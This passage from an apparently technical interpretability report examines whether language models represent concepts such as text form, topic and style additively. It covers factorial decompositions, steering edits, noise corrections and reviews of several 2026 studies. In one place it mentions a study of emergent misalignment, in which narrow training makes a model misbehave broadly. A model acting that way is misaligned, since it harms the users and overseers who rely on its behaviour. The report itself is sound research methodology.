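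The same interaction causes a larger relative error when a concept's main effect is weak. In the example, changing cooking to law requires an edit of (2, 6) for lists and (2, 2) for stories. The average edit, (2, 4), misses by 32 per cent of the correct edit's length for lists and 71 per cent for stories. A single interaction share for the whole design can therefore hide a large error for one concept.

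The dot product of the two correct shape edits is 4(‖S‖² − ‖I‖²), which is 32 here, a cosine of 0.8. If the interaction I were longer than the main effect S, the dot product would be negative and the edits would point more than 90 degrees apart. Shu found this in the middle layers of three small models for prompts that assign colours to two people.

Making two edits together can also hide errors. Suppose a researcher wants to turn the cooking story at (−4, −1) into the legal list at (4, 3). The average edits, (6, 0) for shape and (2, 4) for domain, are each wrong on their own, but together they lead exactly to (4, 3) because the interaction has the same sign in both cells and doesn't need to change. A researcher who tests only the pair could conclude that both edits are accurate. The correct edits from the starting point are (6, −2) for shape and (2, 2) for domain, but together they lead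 to (4, −1), which misses the target by 4I. To edit one concept at a time, the researcher has to recompute the second edit after the first has changed the context.

### From measuring to intervening

Whether a 32 per cent error matters depends on the later layers, which may ignore the second entry or rely on it heavily. To find out, a researcher can change the activation and observe the output:

1. Estimate the terms from one set of texts, and keep texts with new wordings for testing.
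2. Swap one concept's component. To replace a story's shape with that of a list, add either the average edit 2S or the edit for that domain and register.
3. Let the model continue, and measure shape, domain and register in the output. Repeat this in every cell where the edit applies.
4. Edit a second concept on its own. Then make both edits in one run, and compare the changes in all three concepts with the sum of the changes from the separate edits.
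5. Repeat the runs with control edits of the same size.

Arora and colleagues also used the same decomposition to remove one interaction term at a time, keep only one term and the mean, or replace a term with the corresponding one from another kind of prompt. They changed the activation only at the last token, so later layers could recompute missing information from other positions. To measure this recovery, they also ran the model with only the mean left. These tests are necessary because a term can be highly structured without affecting the answer. Removing some highly structured interactions barely changed accuracy.

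Shu's controls test whether the direction of a component matters. Shu removed the component from a test prompt and put back either a version estimated from prompts with other names, the same version with its sign reversed, or a random vector of equal length. If the first restores the output better than the other two, neither the size of the edit nor the presence of any vector along the same line can explain the result.

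The researcher should also report effects separately for each context, because an average over contexts could be close to zero even if an edit has a reliable effect in each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shu added the same vector at the same strength for two sets of prompts and shifted the model's choice in opposite directions. The two sets also differed in their answer words, so we can't tell from this result what caused the reversal.

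The edits should be realistic in size. The difference between two cell means is about as large as the change the texts themselves produce. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, measured selectivity after setting a feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, so some of the side effects they found might not occur with smaller edits.

Measuring the concepts in the output can also introduce error. If the model answers a multiple-choice question about register, an edit that seems to favour "formal" might instead favour the letter C or the last row. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) separates these explanations with another factorial design. It crosses six assignments of meanings to answers, three sets of labels and six row orders, giving 108 conditions for each steering direction and test pair. For open-ended text, classifiers or human judges can score all three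 concepts, provided they score each one accurately when the others change.

### What the results would show

The interaction share measures non-additivity in the activations, while joint edits test whether the output responds additively to changes in them. Adding two fixed vectors to an activation always moves it by their sum, whatever the value of I. If their effects on the output don't add, the cause is in the later layers or the scale used to measure the output. A model can therefore have a large interaction in its activations and still respond additively to edits.

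| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| High overlap, negligible interaction share | The concepts add, and the average edit works in every context, but removing one concept's direction also removes part of the other |
| Overlap near chance, substantial interaction share | The average directions are separate, but the correct edit for at least one concept depends on the others |
| Substantial interaction share, but removing the interaction leaves the output unchanged | The activation holds the combination, but the measured outputs do not depend on it at that layer and position |
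| An edit changes only its target, and joint effects add | The concepts are separately controllable for the outputs and strengths tested |
| An edit changes other concepts too, and joint effects add | The edit has side effects, but they are predictable |
| Each edit is selective on its own, but joint effects do not add | Later layers combine the two concepts |
| An edit changes nothing, although a probe can read the concept | The model may not use this direction, or may recover the information from elsewhere |

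No result in the table settles all the meanings of entanglement, so a study needs to report overlap, interaction share, selectivity and additivity separately.

### Noise that looks like an interaction

An interaction is what remains after subtracting the main effects, and this remainder includes sampling error. If each of the eight cell means contains independent random error with an expected squared length of v, every term gains v/8 in expected squared length, because it averages the errors of all eight cells. Four of the seven terms are interactions, so noise alone would produce an interaction share of about 57 per cent. With four shapes, four domains and three registers, 39 of the 47 dimensions belong to interactions, so noise alone would produce a share of about 83 per cent.

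Noise can also matter when the main effects are strong. In the plane example, suppose individual texts lie at an average squared distance of 40 from their cell mean, and the researcher averages ten texts per cell. Each mean then has an expected squared error of 4, which adds an average of 1 to each of the three terms. Even if the true interaction were zero, its measured share would be about 1/17, almost as large as the 1/15 in the example.

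Houghton and colleagues remove this bias by splitting the texts in each cell in half. They estimate every term separately in each half and use the dot product of the two estimates in place of the squared length. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, the dot product equals the true squared length on average. They redraw the split 200 times to get an interval for the result.

The method was tested on artificial activations with known components. With 24 observations per cell, the median estimate was 0.101 for a true interaction share of 0.100. When the true share was zero, the interval excluded zero in about 5 per cent of runs, which is the expected rate of false alarms. Even when the variance within cells was 50 times the variance between them, the median estimate was 0.202 for a true share of 0.20.

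Splitting the texts into halves removes only errors that differ between the halves. If every casual legal text follows the same template, the template's peculiarities appear in both halves and look like a real effect. The two halves should therefore use different templates or source passages.

Small subspaces also make overlap harder to detect. When Houghton and colleagues built some overlap between two main effects into artificial activations, their test detected it in 89 per cent of runs with 2,048 dimensions but only 9 per cent with 8 dimensions. Failing to find overlap in such a small subspace is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

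### Coordinates with very large values

A few coordinates have far more variance than the rest and can dominate every squared length and dot product. The interaction share and the overlap would then mostly reflect those coordinates. To limit this, Houghton and colleagues divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the terms.

This correction changes what the experiment measures as well as the noise. In the plane example, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the four cells raises the interaction share from 6.7 to 10 per cent and lowers the overlap between S and D from 0.20 to 0.11. Neither the raw nor the rescaled figures are right in general, because later layers may weight the coordinates differently. A researcher can report both, and should convert an edit back to the original scale before adding it to the model's activations.

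### Combinations that don't exist

Some values are hard to combine. A casual statute or a recipe written like a contract may be so unusual that the oddness itself changes the model's activations. This change affects only some cells, so it counts as an interaction. The best remedy is to choose values that all occur together naturally, such as plain and formal prose instead of slang and legalese.

Leaving out even one awkward cell creates a different problem, because seven cell means cannot determine eight vectors. Setting I_SDR to zero makes the other seven vectors solvable, but any real three-way interaction then distorts the estimates. If a researcher runs only the four cells in which s × d × r is +1, s equals d × r in each of them, so the estimate of S is really S + I_DR. The researcher then cannot tell whether a difference comes from shape or from the interaction between domain and register.

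Partial designs are safer with more factors. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) varies five on-off choices in the training of small language models and runs 16 of the 32 combinations. This selection keeps single effects and pairwise interactions separate from one another but mixes them with interactions of three or more choices, so the estimates can be interpreted only if those higher interactions are small. Partial designs are tempting because every added concept multiplies the number of combinations. The prompts with three months already have 12³ = 1,728 combinations for each wording.

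Even a complete design can contain cells that are unusual for reasons unrelated to the question being tested. Arora and colleagues found that in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between the first two months had an average length of 7.4 when the months were the same and between 2.3 and 5.9 when they differed. They computed the decomposition from all the prompts, excluded prompts with repeated months from their main summaries, and then reran the analysis with those prompts included. Reporting how much each cell contributes to the interaction would also help for shape and domain.

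Length can also be confounded with content. Arora and colleagues required every value of a factor to have the same number of tokens, so they couldn't use the hours of the day with models that split numbers into single digits. A researcher comparing lists with stories can't match them token for token, but can match their total lengths, end every text with the same sentence, and record the activation there.

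### Register that leaks into domain

Researchers often ask a language model to write the prompts. If they request casual and formal legal texts, the model may write about disputes between flatmates for the casual ones and produce indemnity clauses for the formal ones. The texts then differ in how legal they are as well as in how formal they are.

Suppose the activation depends additively on domain and register, but casual legal texts have a domain value of only 0.6, while the three other kinds of text have their intended values of +1 or −1. The estimated effect of register is then R + 0.1D, which makes the concepts appear to overlap even if R and D are at right angles, and a false interaction of 0.1D also appears. Adding more texts of the same kind would make the estimates of these false effects more precise but would not remove them.

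Rewriting the same passage in each register limits how much the domain changes with the register. Judges who don't know the intended labels can also score every text on all three concepts to check whether register scores are equal across domains and domain scores are equal across registers. Mueller and colleagues avoid the problem by generating sentences from a grammar with labels for each concept, but this restricts them to a narrow range of text.

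The same problem can affect the readout. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) crosses formal and informal language with emotional and neutral content, and tests for an interaction in the scores of four sets of words. The language model Gemini generated both the texts and the word sets. The set for formal, emotional language includes "devastated", while the set for informal, emotional language includes "totally" and "literally". Claflin reports a significant interaction (p = 0.027), but with only one word set per combination, the interaction could come from these particular words. Testing several independently written sets per combination would show whether it generalises.

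### Probabilities and log-odds

Changing the scale of the readout can create or remove an interaction. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its alternative. Suppose a formal output has a log-odds of 0, or a probability of 50 per cent. A register edit or a domain edit alone adds 2 to the log-odds, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. Both edits together add 4, which raises it to 98 per cent. The edits don't interact in log-odds, but they do in probability, where the joint gain is 48 percentage points and the separate gains sum to 76.

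Effects can also add in probabilities but not in log-odds. If each edit alone raises the probability from 50 to 70 per cent and both together raise it to 90 per cent, the joint gain of 40 percentage points equals the sum of the separate gains. In log-odds, each edit alone adds 0.85 and both together add 2.20, which is more than the sum.

There are theoretical reasons to start with log-odds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that concepts have nearly orthogonal directions and that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation. Under these assumptions, steering shifts the log-odds in proportion to its strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) finds that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength increases, as a linear shift in log-odds would produce.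 Mueller and colleagues also chose log-odds because these are more likely to add when probabilities are very high or low.

These arguments depend on assumptions that may fail in a particular model, so a researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results and report the results on the other scale too. An interaction that changes only the size of an effect may disappear under another scale. But if an edit makes the output more formal in law and less formal in cooking, no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction.

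## Are form, topic and style stored apart?

No published experiment appears to cross shape, domain and register inside a low-dimensional subspace. The closest studies vary two properties, either form and content, syntax and meaning, or register and domain. Most test whether one property can still be read from the activations when the other varies, which is mainly evidence about overlap, and few estimate interactions between the two.

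### One idea in six forms

In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote out 18 reasoning concepts, such as modus ponens and the greatest common divisor, in six forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps. The English version of modus ponens is about rain making the ground wet, while the mathematical version derives Q from P → Q and P. They used three examples of each concept in each form, 324 texts in total, and recorded the last token's activation in every layer of five base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters.

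They found directions for the concepts by averaging each concept's activations over all forms and examples, running PCA on the 18 averages and keeping ten directions. Every concept appears equally often in every form, so the main effect of form is the same in all 18 averages, and PCA removes it by subtracting their mean. For the forms, they averaged over concepts instead, which gave six averages that span five dimensions.

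Yuan and Su then ranked all pairs of texts by the distance between their activations. The concept score is the rank correlation between these distances and whether the two texts have the same concept or different ones. The form score is the same correlation for form. Because only about 5 per cent of the pairs share a concept and 16 per cent share a form, a perfect ordering would score about 0.39 for concept and 0.64 for form, not 1.

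| Space in Llama-3.1-8B | Concept score | Form score |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.165 | 0.525 |
| Concept subspace (10 dimensions) | 0.368 | 0.015 |
| Form subspace (5 dimensions) | −0.007 | 0.634 |
| Highest possible score | 0.39 | 0.64 |

In the full stream, texts group mainly by form. Each subspace orders the texts almost perfectly by one property and hardly at all by the other. The three other models with at least 3 billion parameters gave similar results, but GPT-2 XL, the smallest model, still had a form score of 0.118 in its concept subspace.

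Averaging over forms does not guarantee low form scores in the concept subspace. Suppose changing the concept moves the activation by (2, 4) and changing the form moves it by (6, 0). The concept averages differ only along (2, 4), but the form change has a component in that direction, so form would still be detectable in the concept subspace. The low form scores are therefore evidence that the concept and form subspaces overlap little. They are weaker evidence that training has separated them, because two unrelated subspaces of ten and five dimensions would hardly overlap in a 4,096-dimensional space.

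The concept scores are partly inflated, because Yuan and Su computed them on the same texts they used to find the subspace. When they found the subspace from nine concepts and tested it on the other nine, the concept score in Llama was 0.31. A perfect ordering of nine concepts would score about 0.53, so the score fell from about 95 per cent of its maximum to 58 per cent. In the full stream it was 43 per cent. The subspace carries over to new concepts, but much less well than the table suggests.

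The small number of dimensions is also partly due to the design, since 18 averages can span at most 17. Within that limit, a few directions account for most of the concept score. Llama's score was 0.265 with one direction, 0.354 with five, 0.368 with ten and 0.374 with all 17.

None of these numbers measures the interaction between concept and form. The 18 × 6 = 108 combinations allow up to 17 × 5 = 85 dimensions of interaction, and averaging removes all of them before the search for a subspace begins. Probes give an indirect hint of the interaction's size. Yuan and Su trained a probe to name the concept from texts in one form and tested it on another form. It was right 53.9 per cent of the time in Llama's full stream and 71.9 per cent in the concept subspace, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing. Much of what identifies a concept is thus common to several forms. The errors could come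 from interactions or from training on only 54 texts.

The same texts would allow a direct estimate, because the design is a complete factorial. Noise alone would put about 79 per cent of the variance between combinations into the interaction, so the estimate would need to correct for it.

### Moving the concept between forms

Yuan and Su tested whether models use the concept subspace by running them on two texts that express the same concept in different forms. They copied part of the activation from one run into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same.

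| Part copied | Share of top ten tokens preserved |
|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Concept subspace | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most variance | 60–74% |
| Full activation | 44–56% |

They read the second row as evidence that the concept information in one form is compatible with processing in another. That is possible, but the test can't confirm it, because copying the activation would also change almost nothing if both forms already had nearly the same activation in the subspace, or if later layers ignored the subspace. Copying along the directions with the most variance does more damage partly because activations differ most along them, which makes the edit larger. The exact percentages are also uncertain, since all five models' averages for the concept subspace lie outside their own 95 per cent confidence intervals. Copying a different concept and checking whether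 the output changes to match would be a stronger test, like the swaps between relations that Tang and colleagues made.

Removing the subspaces altogether is more informative. Yuan and Su measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Removing the ten concept directions gave a divergence between 0.05 and 0.43, depending on the model, and removing the five form directions gave between 0.70 and 2.02. So the concept directions have some effect on the next token, but the form directions have a larger one, even though there are half as many. This makes sense because the measurement is at the last token, where the model has to continue in Python or French whatever the idea is. However, removing a direction deletes the activation's average along it as well as the differences between texts, so some of the divergence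 may have nothing to do with concept or form.

Some forms are also closer to each other than others. When Yuan and Su copied the full activation from English into mathematical notation, 65 to 73 per cent of the top tokens survived, compared with 16 to 22 per cent from English into code. They suggest that prose and mathematics both describe reasoning, while code carries it out. Python's strict rules about what can come next could also produce this gap, without any difference in how the model represents the reasoning.

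*Beyond Language* finds form directions by averaging over concepts, whereas *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) finds them from differences between activations. The researchers gave a model the same input with different instructions for how to answer, such as Yes or No, A or B, or a full sentence, and subtracted one activation from the other. This cancels anything the input contributes equally to both. A singular value decomposition then gives the directions that recur across inputs. The researchers chose how many to keep by comparing results from two halves of the data, and the median was eight.

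They removed these directions from the readout, the weights that turn the activation into a judgement, and did not change the activation itself. If w is the readout and the columns of E are the directions, the new readout is (I − EEᵀ)w. It no longer responds to anything along those directions, including any part of the judgement that lies there, so the method works best when the judgement and its expression overlap little.

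### When format accounts for 96.8 per cent of the variance

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the model represents each format of a problem in its own subspace and never merges them. They generated logic circuits with 12 to 16 gates and asked how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. They wrote each problem in 15 formats, including plain English, Boolean expressions and a connection matrix, and averaged Qwen3-32B's activations over the tokens of each prompt. In the last layer, format accounted for 96.8 per cent of the variance, and the silhouette score for clustering by format was 0.93.

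Neither figure supports that conclusion. Suppose format sets the first entry of the activation to 5.5 or −5.5, and circuit sets the second to 1 or −1. Format then accounts for 30.25 of the 31.25 units of variance, or 96.8 per cent. With many texts at each of the four points, the silhouette score for grouping by format is about 0.91. Yet the circuit axis is at right angles to the format axis, the circuit has the same effect in both formats, and projecting onto the second entry recovers it perfectly.

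Now suppose the circuit changes the second entry in one format and the third entry in the other. The activations are (5.5, 1, 0) and (5.5, −1, 0) in the first format, and (−5.5, 0, 1) and (−5.5, 0, −1) in the second. The variance share and the silhouette score are the same as before, but a probe trained to tell the circuits apart in one format would fail in the other, and half of the remaining variance is now interaction. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining 3.2 per cent to logical content, but it could equally be a mixture of content and interaction, which they do not separate.

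Most of the format effect also exists before the model has processed anything. At layer 0, where each activation is the initial vector of its token, format accounted for 97.8 per cent of the variance. An average of initial vectors reflects little more than which tokens a prompt contains. Changing the format replaces most of these tokens and can lengthen the prompt from about 250 tokens to about 2,000, whereas changing the circuit mostly rearranges the same gate names and labels.

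The two studies are therefore compatible. Yuan and Su also found that form dominates the full stream but that a few directions hold the concept across forms. Content was more likely to show up in their study because they varied it more (18 kinds of reasoning rather than one kind of circuit) and used only the last token. The share of variance that a property accounts for depends on how much the researcher varied it.

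Qwen's accuracy depended on the format of the problems. It answered all of them correctly when they were written as Boolean expressions, 88.75 per cent in plain English and 13.75 per cent as Petri nets, a notation for processes that run in parallel. This gap implies that Qwen did not extract the same circuit equally well from every format. But we can't tell from accuracy alone whether it represented the circuit differently or failed to work it out at all.

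### The kind of response and its content

Guda's factorial prompts, which vary the wording of 14 questions but not their answers, come closest to the design this question needs. Guda measured how far paraphrasing moves the activation within D, the high-variance part nearest the prediction, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. The size of the effect was at most 0.063 in the instruction-tuned models but reached 0.22 in base Mistral 7B and 0.26 in base Gemma 27B. D also separated the questions more sharply after instruction tuning. Instruction tuning thus seems to make this small subspace less sensitive to wording and more sensitive to content. However, an average effect near zero doesn't rule out an interaction, since opposite effects on different questions would cancel.

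Guda's interventions test form more directly. Rotating D throughout generation often changed the kind of response, for example by replacing prose with a list or switching to the third person. Rotating S, the next part by variance, did this in only 8.8 per cent of outputs. In 77.1 per cent, the kind of response stayed the same but the content changed. In one case, Llama 8B repeated the first 25 tokens of its original answer about consciousness, then discussed the philosopher David Chalmers.

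D appears to hold the form of a response and S its content, but timing may explain some of the difference. Rotating D changed the first token in 64.0 per cent of outputs, compared with 28.2 per cent for S. The first few words of a response largely determine whether it will be a story, a list or a comment, so any edit that acts early tends to change the form. Comparing only outputs that diverge at the same token position would help separate these explanations.

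### Syntax and meaning

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, separated a sentence's grammatical pattern from its meaning. This contrast is narrower than the one between a list and a story, but they tested it in both directions. Their main model was DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and they used about 2,000 sentences of up to ten words.

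For each sentence, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "You could neatly arrange the items" for "We must carefully observe the rules". The average should keep what these sentences have in common, which is mostly syntax. To isolate meaning, they averaged the activations of the sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the original activation's projection onto one of these averages and measured what remained.

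One measure was how well a probe could identify a sentence's sequence of parts of speech. Another was how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three sentences most similar to it. Each figure below is the best result from any layer.

| Removed from the activation | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average for its meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Average for its syntax | 0.10 | 0.90 |
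| Average for an unrelated meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Average for an unrelated syntax | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing syntax almost destroyed syntax accuracy, while removing meaning left it unchanged. Removing syntax also made paraphrases slightly easier to find, perhaps because paraphrases usually differ in syntax and that difference makes them harder to match. By this test, syntax and meaning are almost completely separable.

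In a second test, Acevedo and colleagues compared two sets of sentences by checking whether each sentence has the same nearest neighbours in both. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity between sentences with matching syntax, but removing syntax clearly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Removing an unrelated syntax reduced it less. They conclude that syntax and meaning are only partly separable, and that meaning depends more on syntax than syntax does on meaning.

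Overlap alone does not easily explain this asymmetry. The squared cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, so removing either one takes the same fraction of the other. The researchers also used different data for the two tests, joining the activations of the last three tokens to measure syntax and averaging activations over tokens to measure meaning. The labels could also explain the asymmetry. They distinguish past from present verbs and singular from plural nouns, and they mark words such as "must" and "could", all of which are part of a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar. An average over sentences with the same labels will include these distinctions, so removing it will remove some meaning even if the model stores the rest of syntax separately from meaning.

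Each edit removes only one direction, which differs between sentences. Together, the two averages accounted for at most about 40 per cent of an activation's squared length in the middle layers, so much of the syntax and meaning may lie elsewhere. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B, showed the same overall pattern. Acevedo and colleagues did not make these edits while a model generated text, so we don't know whether removing a sentence's syntax this way would leave the meaning of the output unchanged.

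### Register across domains

The most direct evidence on register comes from a control in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly. The control tested whether a change of style corresponds to the same directions in medicine, finance, sports and code.

The model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first wrote a reply to each of 12 user prompts per domain. Nadaf then had it read each reply twice, once after each of two system prompts that called for opposite styles, such as formal and casual or terse and florid. Because the reply's wording didn't change, the difference between the activations reflects only the instruction. Nadaf collected these differences from 24 layers and kept the four strongest directions for each domain.

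The style subspaces of two domains overlapped by 0.801 on average, about a thousand times the chance level of 0.00078. This figure compares the effect of style in one domain with its effect in another, so it is closer to a test for interaction than to a measure of how much style and domain overlap. If changing the style moved the activation by the same vectors in every domain, the overlap would be 1.

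The overlap could be below 1 because of a modest interaction or because of noise. The statistic weights all four directions equally, although most of the style differences lie along two or three. If two domains had the same two strongest directions and their two weakest overlapped by 60 per cent, the overall overlap would be 0.80.

A high overlap doesn't prove that the effects of register and domain add, either. A subspace has no sign, so if "formal" moved the activation by (0, 2) in medicine and (0, −2) in code, the two subspaces would coincide and the overlap would be 1. Formality would then have no average effect across the two domains, only an interaction with domain. Models probably don't represent style this way, but comparing the vectors themselves would rule it out.

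Nadaf's method captures the instruction to be formal rather than formal language itself, since the reply never changes. System prompts with similar wording in different domains could also produce similar activations for reasons unrelated to style. Nadaf first used a single pair of formal and casual prompts throughout, then replaced it with 12 varied pairs because the single pair inflated the overlap.

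Style was less separate from the speaker's apparent character. Nadaf repeated the procedure with system prompts that described a reckless or a cautious writer, then combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for character and another for style. These overlapped by 0.182, more than a hundred times the chance level of 0.0016, mostly along one or two directions. So a property can have nearly the same directions in every domain and still share some of them with another property. Nadaf compared character with style and with topic, but did not compare style with topic, which is the comparison most relevant to this report.

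Domain easily changes along with register, as it does in Guda's most varied prompts. One group of these prompts covers eight registers, including a legal text, a medical case report, sports commentary and a cooking-show transcript, each with its own subject matter.

### Domain

Topic directions were less consistent than style directions in Nadaf's experiment. The system prompts for topic framed the same reply in terms of different subjects, and the resulting subspaces overlapped by 0.455 across the four domains, which is still far above chance. The method probably explains some of the difference from style, because the topic contrasts were more varied and four directions captured less of them.

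*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the directions for a property depend largely on the domain. The researchers learned linear maps that relate an item to the category above it, such as a place to its continent. Each map relied on a low-dimensional subspace. The subspaces for locations and people were largely different, but the categories were arranged similarly inside them.

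If "belongs to a larger category" is a single concept, this is a strong interaction between that concept and domain. But the maps also have to identify which category an item belongs to. The directions that distinguish Africa from Asia have no obvious use for classifying people, so the subspaces would differ even if the model represented the relation itself the same way in every domain.

These comparisons test whether a direction keeps its role when the domain changes. Checking whether texts from different domains form separate clusters is simpler but shows much less, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, in a space with more dimensions than texts. For example, Yuan and Su's 324 texts would be separable in 4,096 dimensions under almost any grouping. The classifier therefore has to work on new texts, preferably with different vocabulary, since words such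 as "plaintiff" and "simmer" are enough to identify a domain.

Clusters can pass these tests even when the properties interact strongly. In the earlier example, going from casual to formal moved the activation by (0, 2, 2) in law and (0, 2, −2) in cooking. The first entry separates the domains and the second separates the registers. A probe for each property would therefore score 100 per cent, even though the interaction accounts for one-third of the variance.

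## Do combinations of concepts have representations of their own?

Clusters and probe scores can look the same whether or not two concepts interact. Two studies from late 2026 measure interaction directly by splitting activations into main effects and a remainder specific to the combination. Neither study uses shape, domain and register, but they show how large interactions can get and what can make them large. "Entangled" here means that concepts interact, and "overlap" refers to a separate property.

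### The same word as a noun and a verb

Houghton and colleagues asked whether a model's activation for the verb "walk" is just the sum of an item effect, which "walk" contributes in every use, and a class effect, which all verbs share. Anything left over is the interaction between item and class, which is specific to "walk" as a verb.

The study used 41,095 English sentences with grammatical annotations. One comparison covered the 78 word forms selected from these sentences that occur at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. Another covered 49 nouns that occur at least ten times each as a subject and as an object. The study ran six models with between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the sentences. Three, the OPT-BabyLM models, were trained on about 100 million words of the kind of language available to children, repeated 20 times. The other three, from the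 Pythia family, were trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text. The table gives each component's share of the squared length at the deepest layer, as a range over the six models.

| Component | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item effect | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class effect | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 9.6–24.5% | 4.5–9.4% |

The interaction was below 1 per cent at the embedding layer and grew with depth. This makes sense, because a model can't distinguish a noun from a verb until it has processed the surrounding words.

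The item and class effects were almost orthogonal. Only 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of the item effect's squared length lay along the class direction, although this was still 4 to 13 times chance. The interaction overlapped more with the two effects, with 7 to 24 per cent of its squared length in the subspace they span (3.5 to 11 times chance). Someone who measured only the overlap between the main effects would have missed the interaction and concluded that word and class are separate.

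The interaction's share looks modest mainly because words differ from one another far more than nouns differ from verbs. The interaction is still much larger than the class effect, so most of the difference between "walk" the noun and "walk" the verb is specific to "walk". In the biggest Pythia model, the interaction accounts for 24.6 per cent of the squared length and the class effect for 8.4 per cent. If we added the average difference between verbs and nouns to a noun, the typical error would be √(24.6 / (8.4 + 24.6)), or 86 per cent, of the correct edit's length. Across the six models, this error is 77 to 87 per cent for changing a noun to a verb and 70 to 80 per cent for changing a subject to an object.

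Houghton and colleagues also tested this with probes, in the largest model of each family. They removed the shared class direction from every activation, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The item effect can't help these probes, because it is the same in every use of the word. The probes were right 90 per cent of the time in OPT-BabyLM and 94 per cent in Pythia. For subjects and objects the figures were 80 and 84 per cent, and with shuffled labels they were all close to 50. Removing the direction that all verbs share is therefore not enough to erase the class from the activations.

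The texts are natural, so the words before a noun differ from those before a verb, as in "the walk" and "to walk", and the interaction might only reflect these preceding words. To test this, Houghton and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each activation from the one before it, using only other words, and computed the interaction in its predictions. At the deepest layer, the predicted interaction accounted for 8 to 21 per cent of the real one, and a non-linear map changed the figure by at most 3 percentage points. Some of the rest may reflect a difference in meaning, since "watch" the noun and "watch" the verb are hardly the same concept. A noun keeps its meaning when it moves from subject to object, which would fit the smaller interaction for grammatical role.

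The interaction is also present in the models' next-token scores. When the researchers multiplied the activations by the unembedding matrix and repeated the analysis, its share changed by at most 4.5 percentage points. But they did not intervene on it, so we don't know how much worse the models' predictions would be without it. It is a small part of any single activation. The interaction accounted for 2 to 8 per cent of the variation between tokens, while the particular context accounted for 56 to 72 per cent.

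### An interaction that the language does not contain

To find out where interactions come from, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages whose structure they controlled. Each example combines one of 60 word forms, one of four classes and one of 400 contexts, and the network has to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 600. In these languages, the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of a word effect, a class effect, a context effect and an interaction between word and class. When the interaction's weight is set to zero, the word and class effects simply add.

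The researchers varied all four weights and spread the interaction over 4 to 177 dimensions, 177 being the most that 60 forms and four classes allow. Each network had one hidden layer of 8 to 256 units, either linear or ReLU, and they ran each configuration from five random starting points. After excluding languages with no item, class or interaction effect, they had 37,800 runs, of which 99.6 per cent converged.

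When the language had no interaction, the linear networks formed none, since a linear function of additive inputs is additive. The ReLU networks often formed interactions anyway. In 45 per cent of their runs, the interval for the interaction share excluded zero, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The interactions were small, with a median share of 0.56 per cent in the widest networks.

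A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit's input is the sum of +1 or −1 for the item and +1 or −1 for the class. The four combinations give inputs of 2, 0, 0 and −2, which are additive, but outputs of 2, 0, 0 and 0. The item effect, the class effect and the interaction in these outputs are all 0.5, so the interaction share is one-third.

A second unit with the opposite input outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2. Subtracting its output from the first unit's gives 2, 0, 0 and −2 again. A network can therefore predict an additive language perfectly while its hidden layer contains an interaction that the output layer cancels.

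Transformers also contain non-linear units, so a small interaction in their activations needn't mean that the combination has a special status in the language. The interactions in the six language models are much larger than the 0.56 per cent in the artificial networks, and they remain in the next-token scores instead of cancelling out. But the artificial networks differ too much from transformers for that figure to serve as a baseline.

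The width of the hidden layer affected both kinds of entanglement. When a language contained an interaction, narrow layers represented less of it, and they also represented the item and class effects along shared directions. Wide ReLU layers represented more of the interaction, and their item and class effects overlapped less than chance. In the language models, however, these effects overlapped more than chance at every width.

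### Who wears which colour

Shu studied binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. A typical prompt is "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears", which the model should continue with "red". Shu varied the two people's colours independently and, in some experiments, also the person being asked about. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. For comparison, Shu used sentences in which the subject and another noun are each singular or plural, and prompts that give each of two entities a colour and a geometric shape.

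| Factors | GPT-2 | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people's colours, shallow layer | 9.5% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Two people's colours, middle layer | 48.9% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| Two people's colours, deep layer | 59.4% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Singular or plural in two nouns, highest of the three layers | 3.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| One entity's colour and the other's geometric shape, middle layer | 0.09% | 1.08% | 0.45% |

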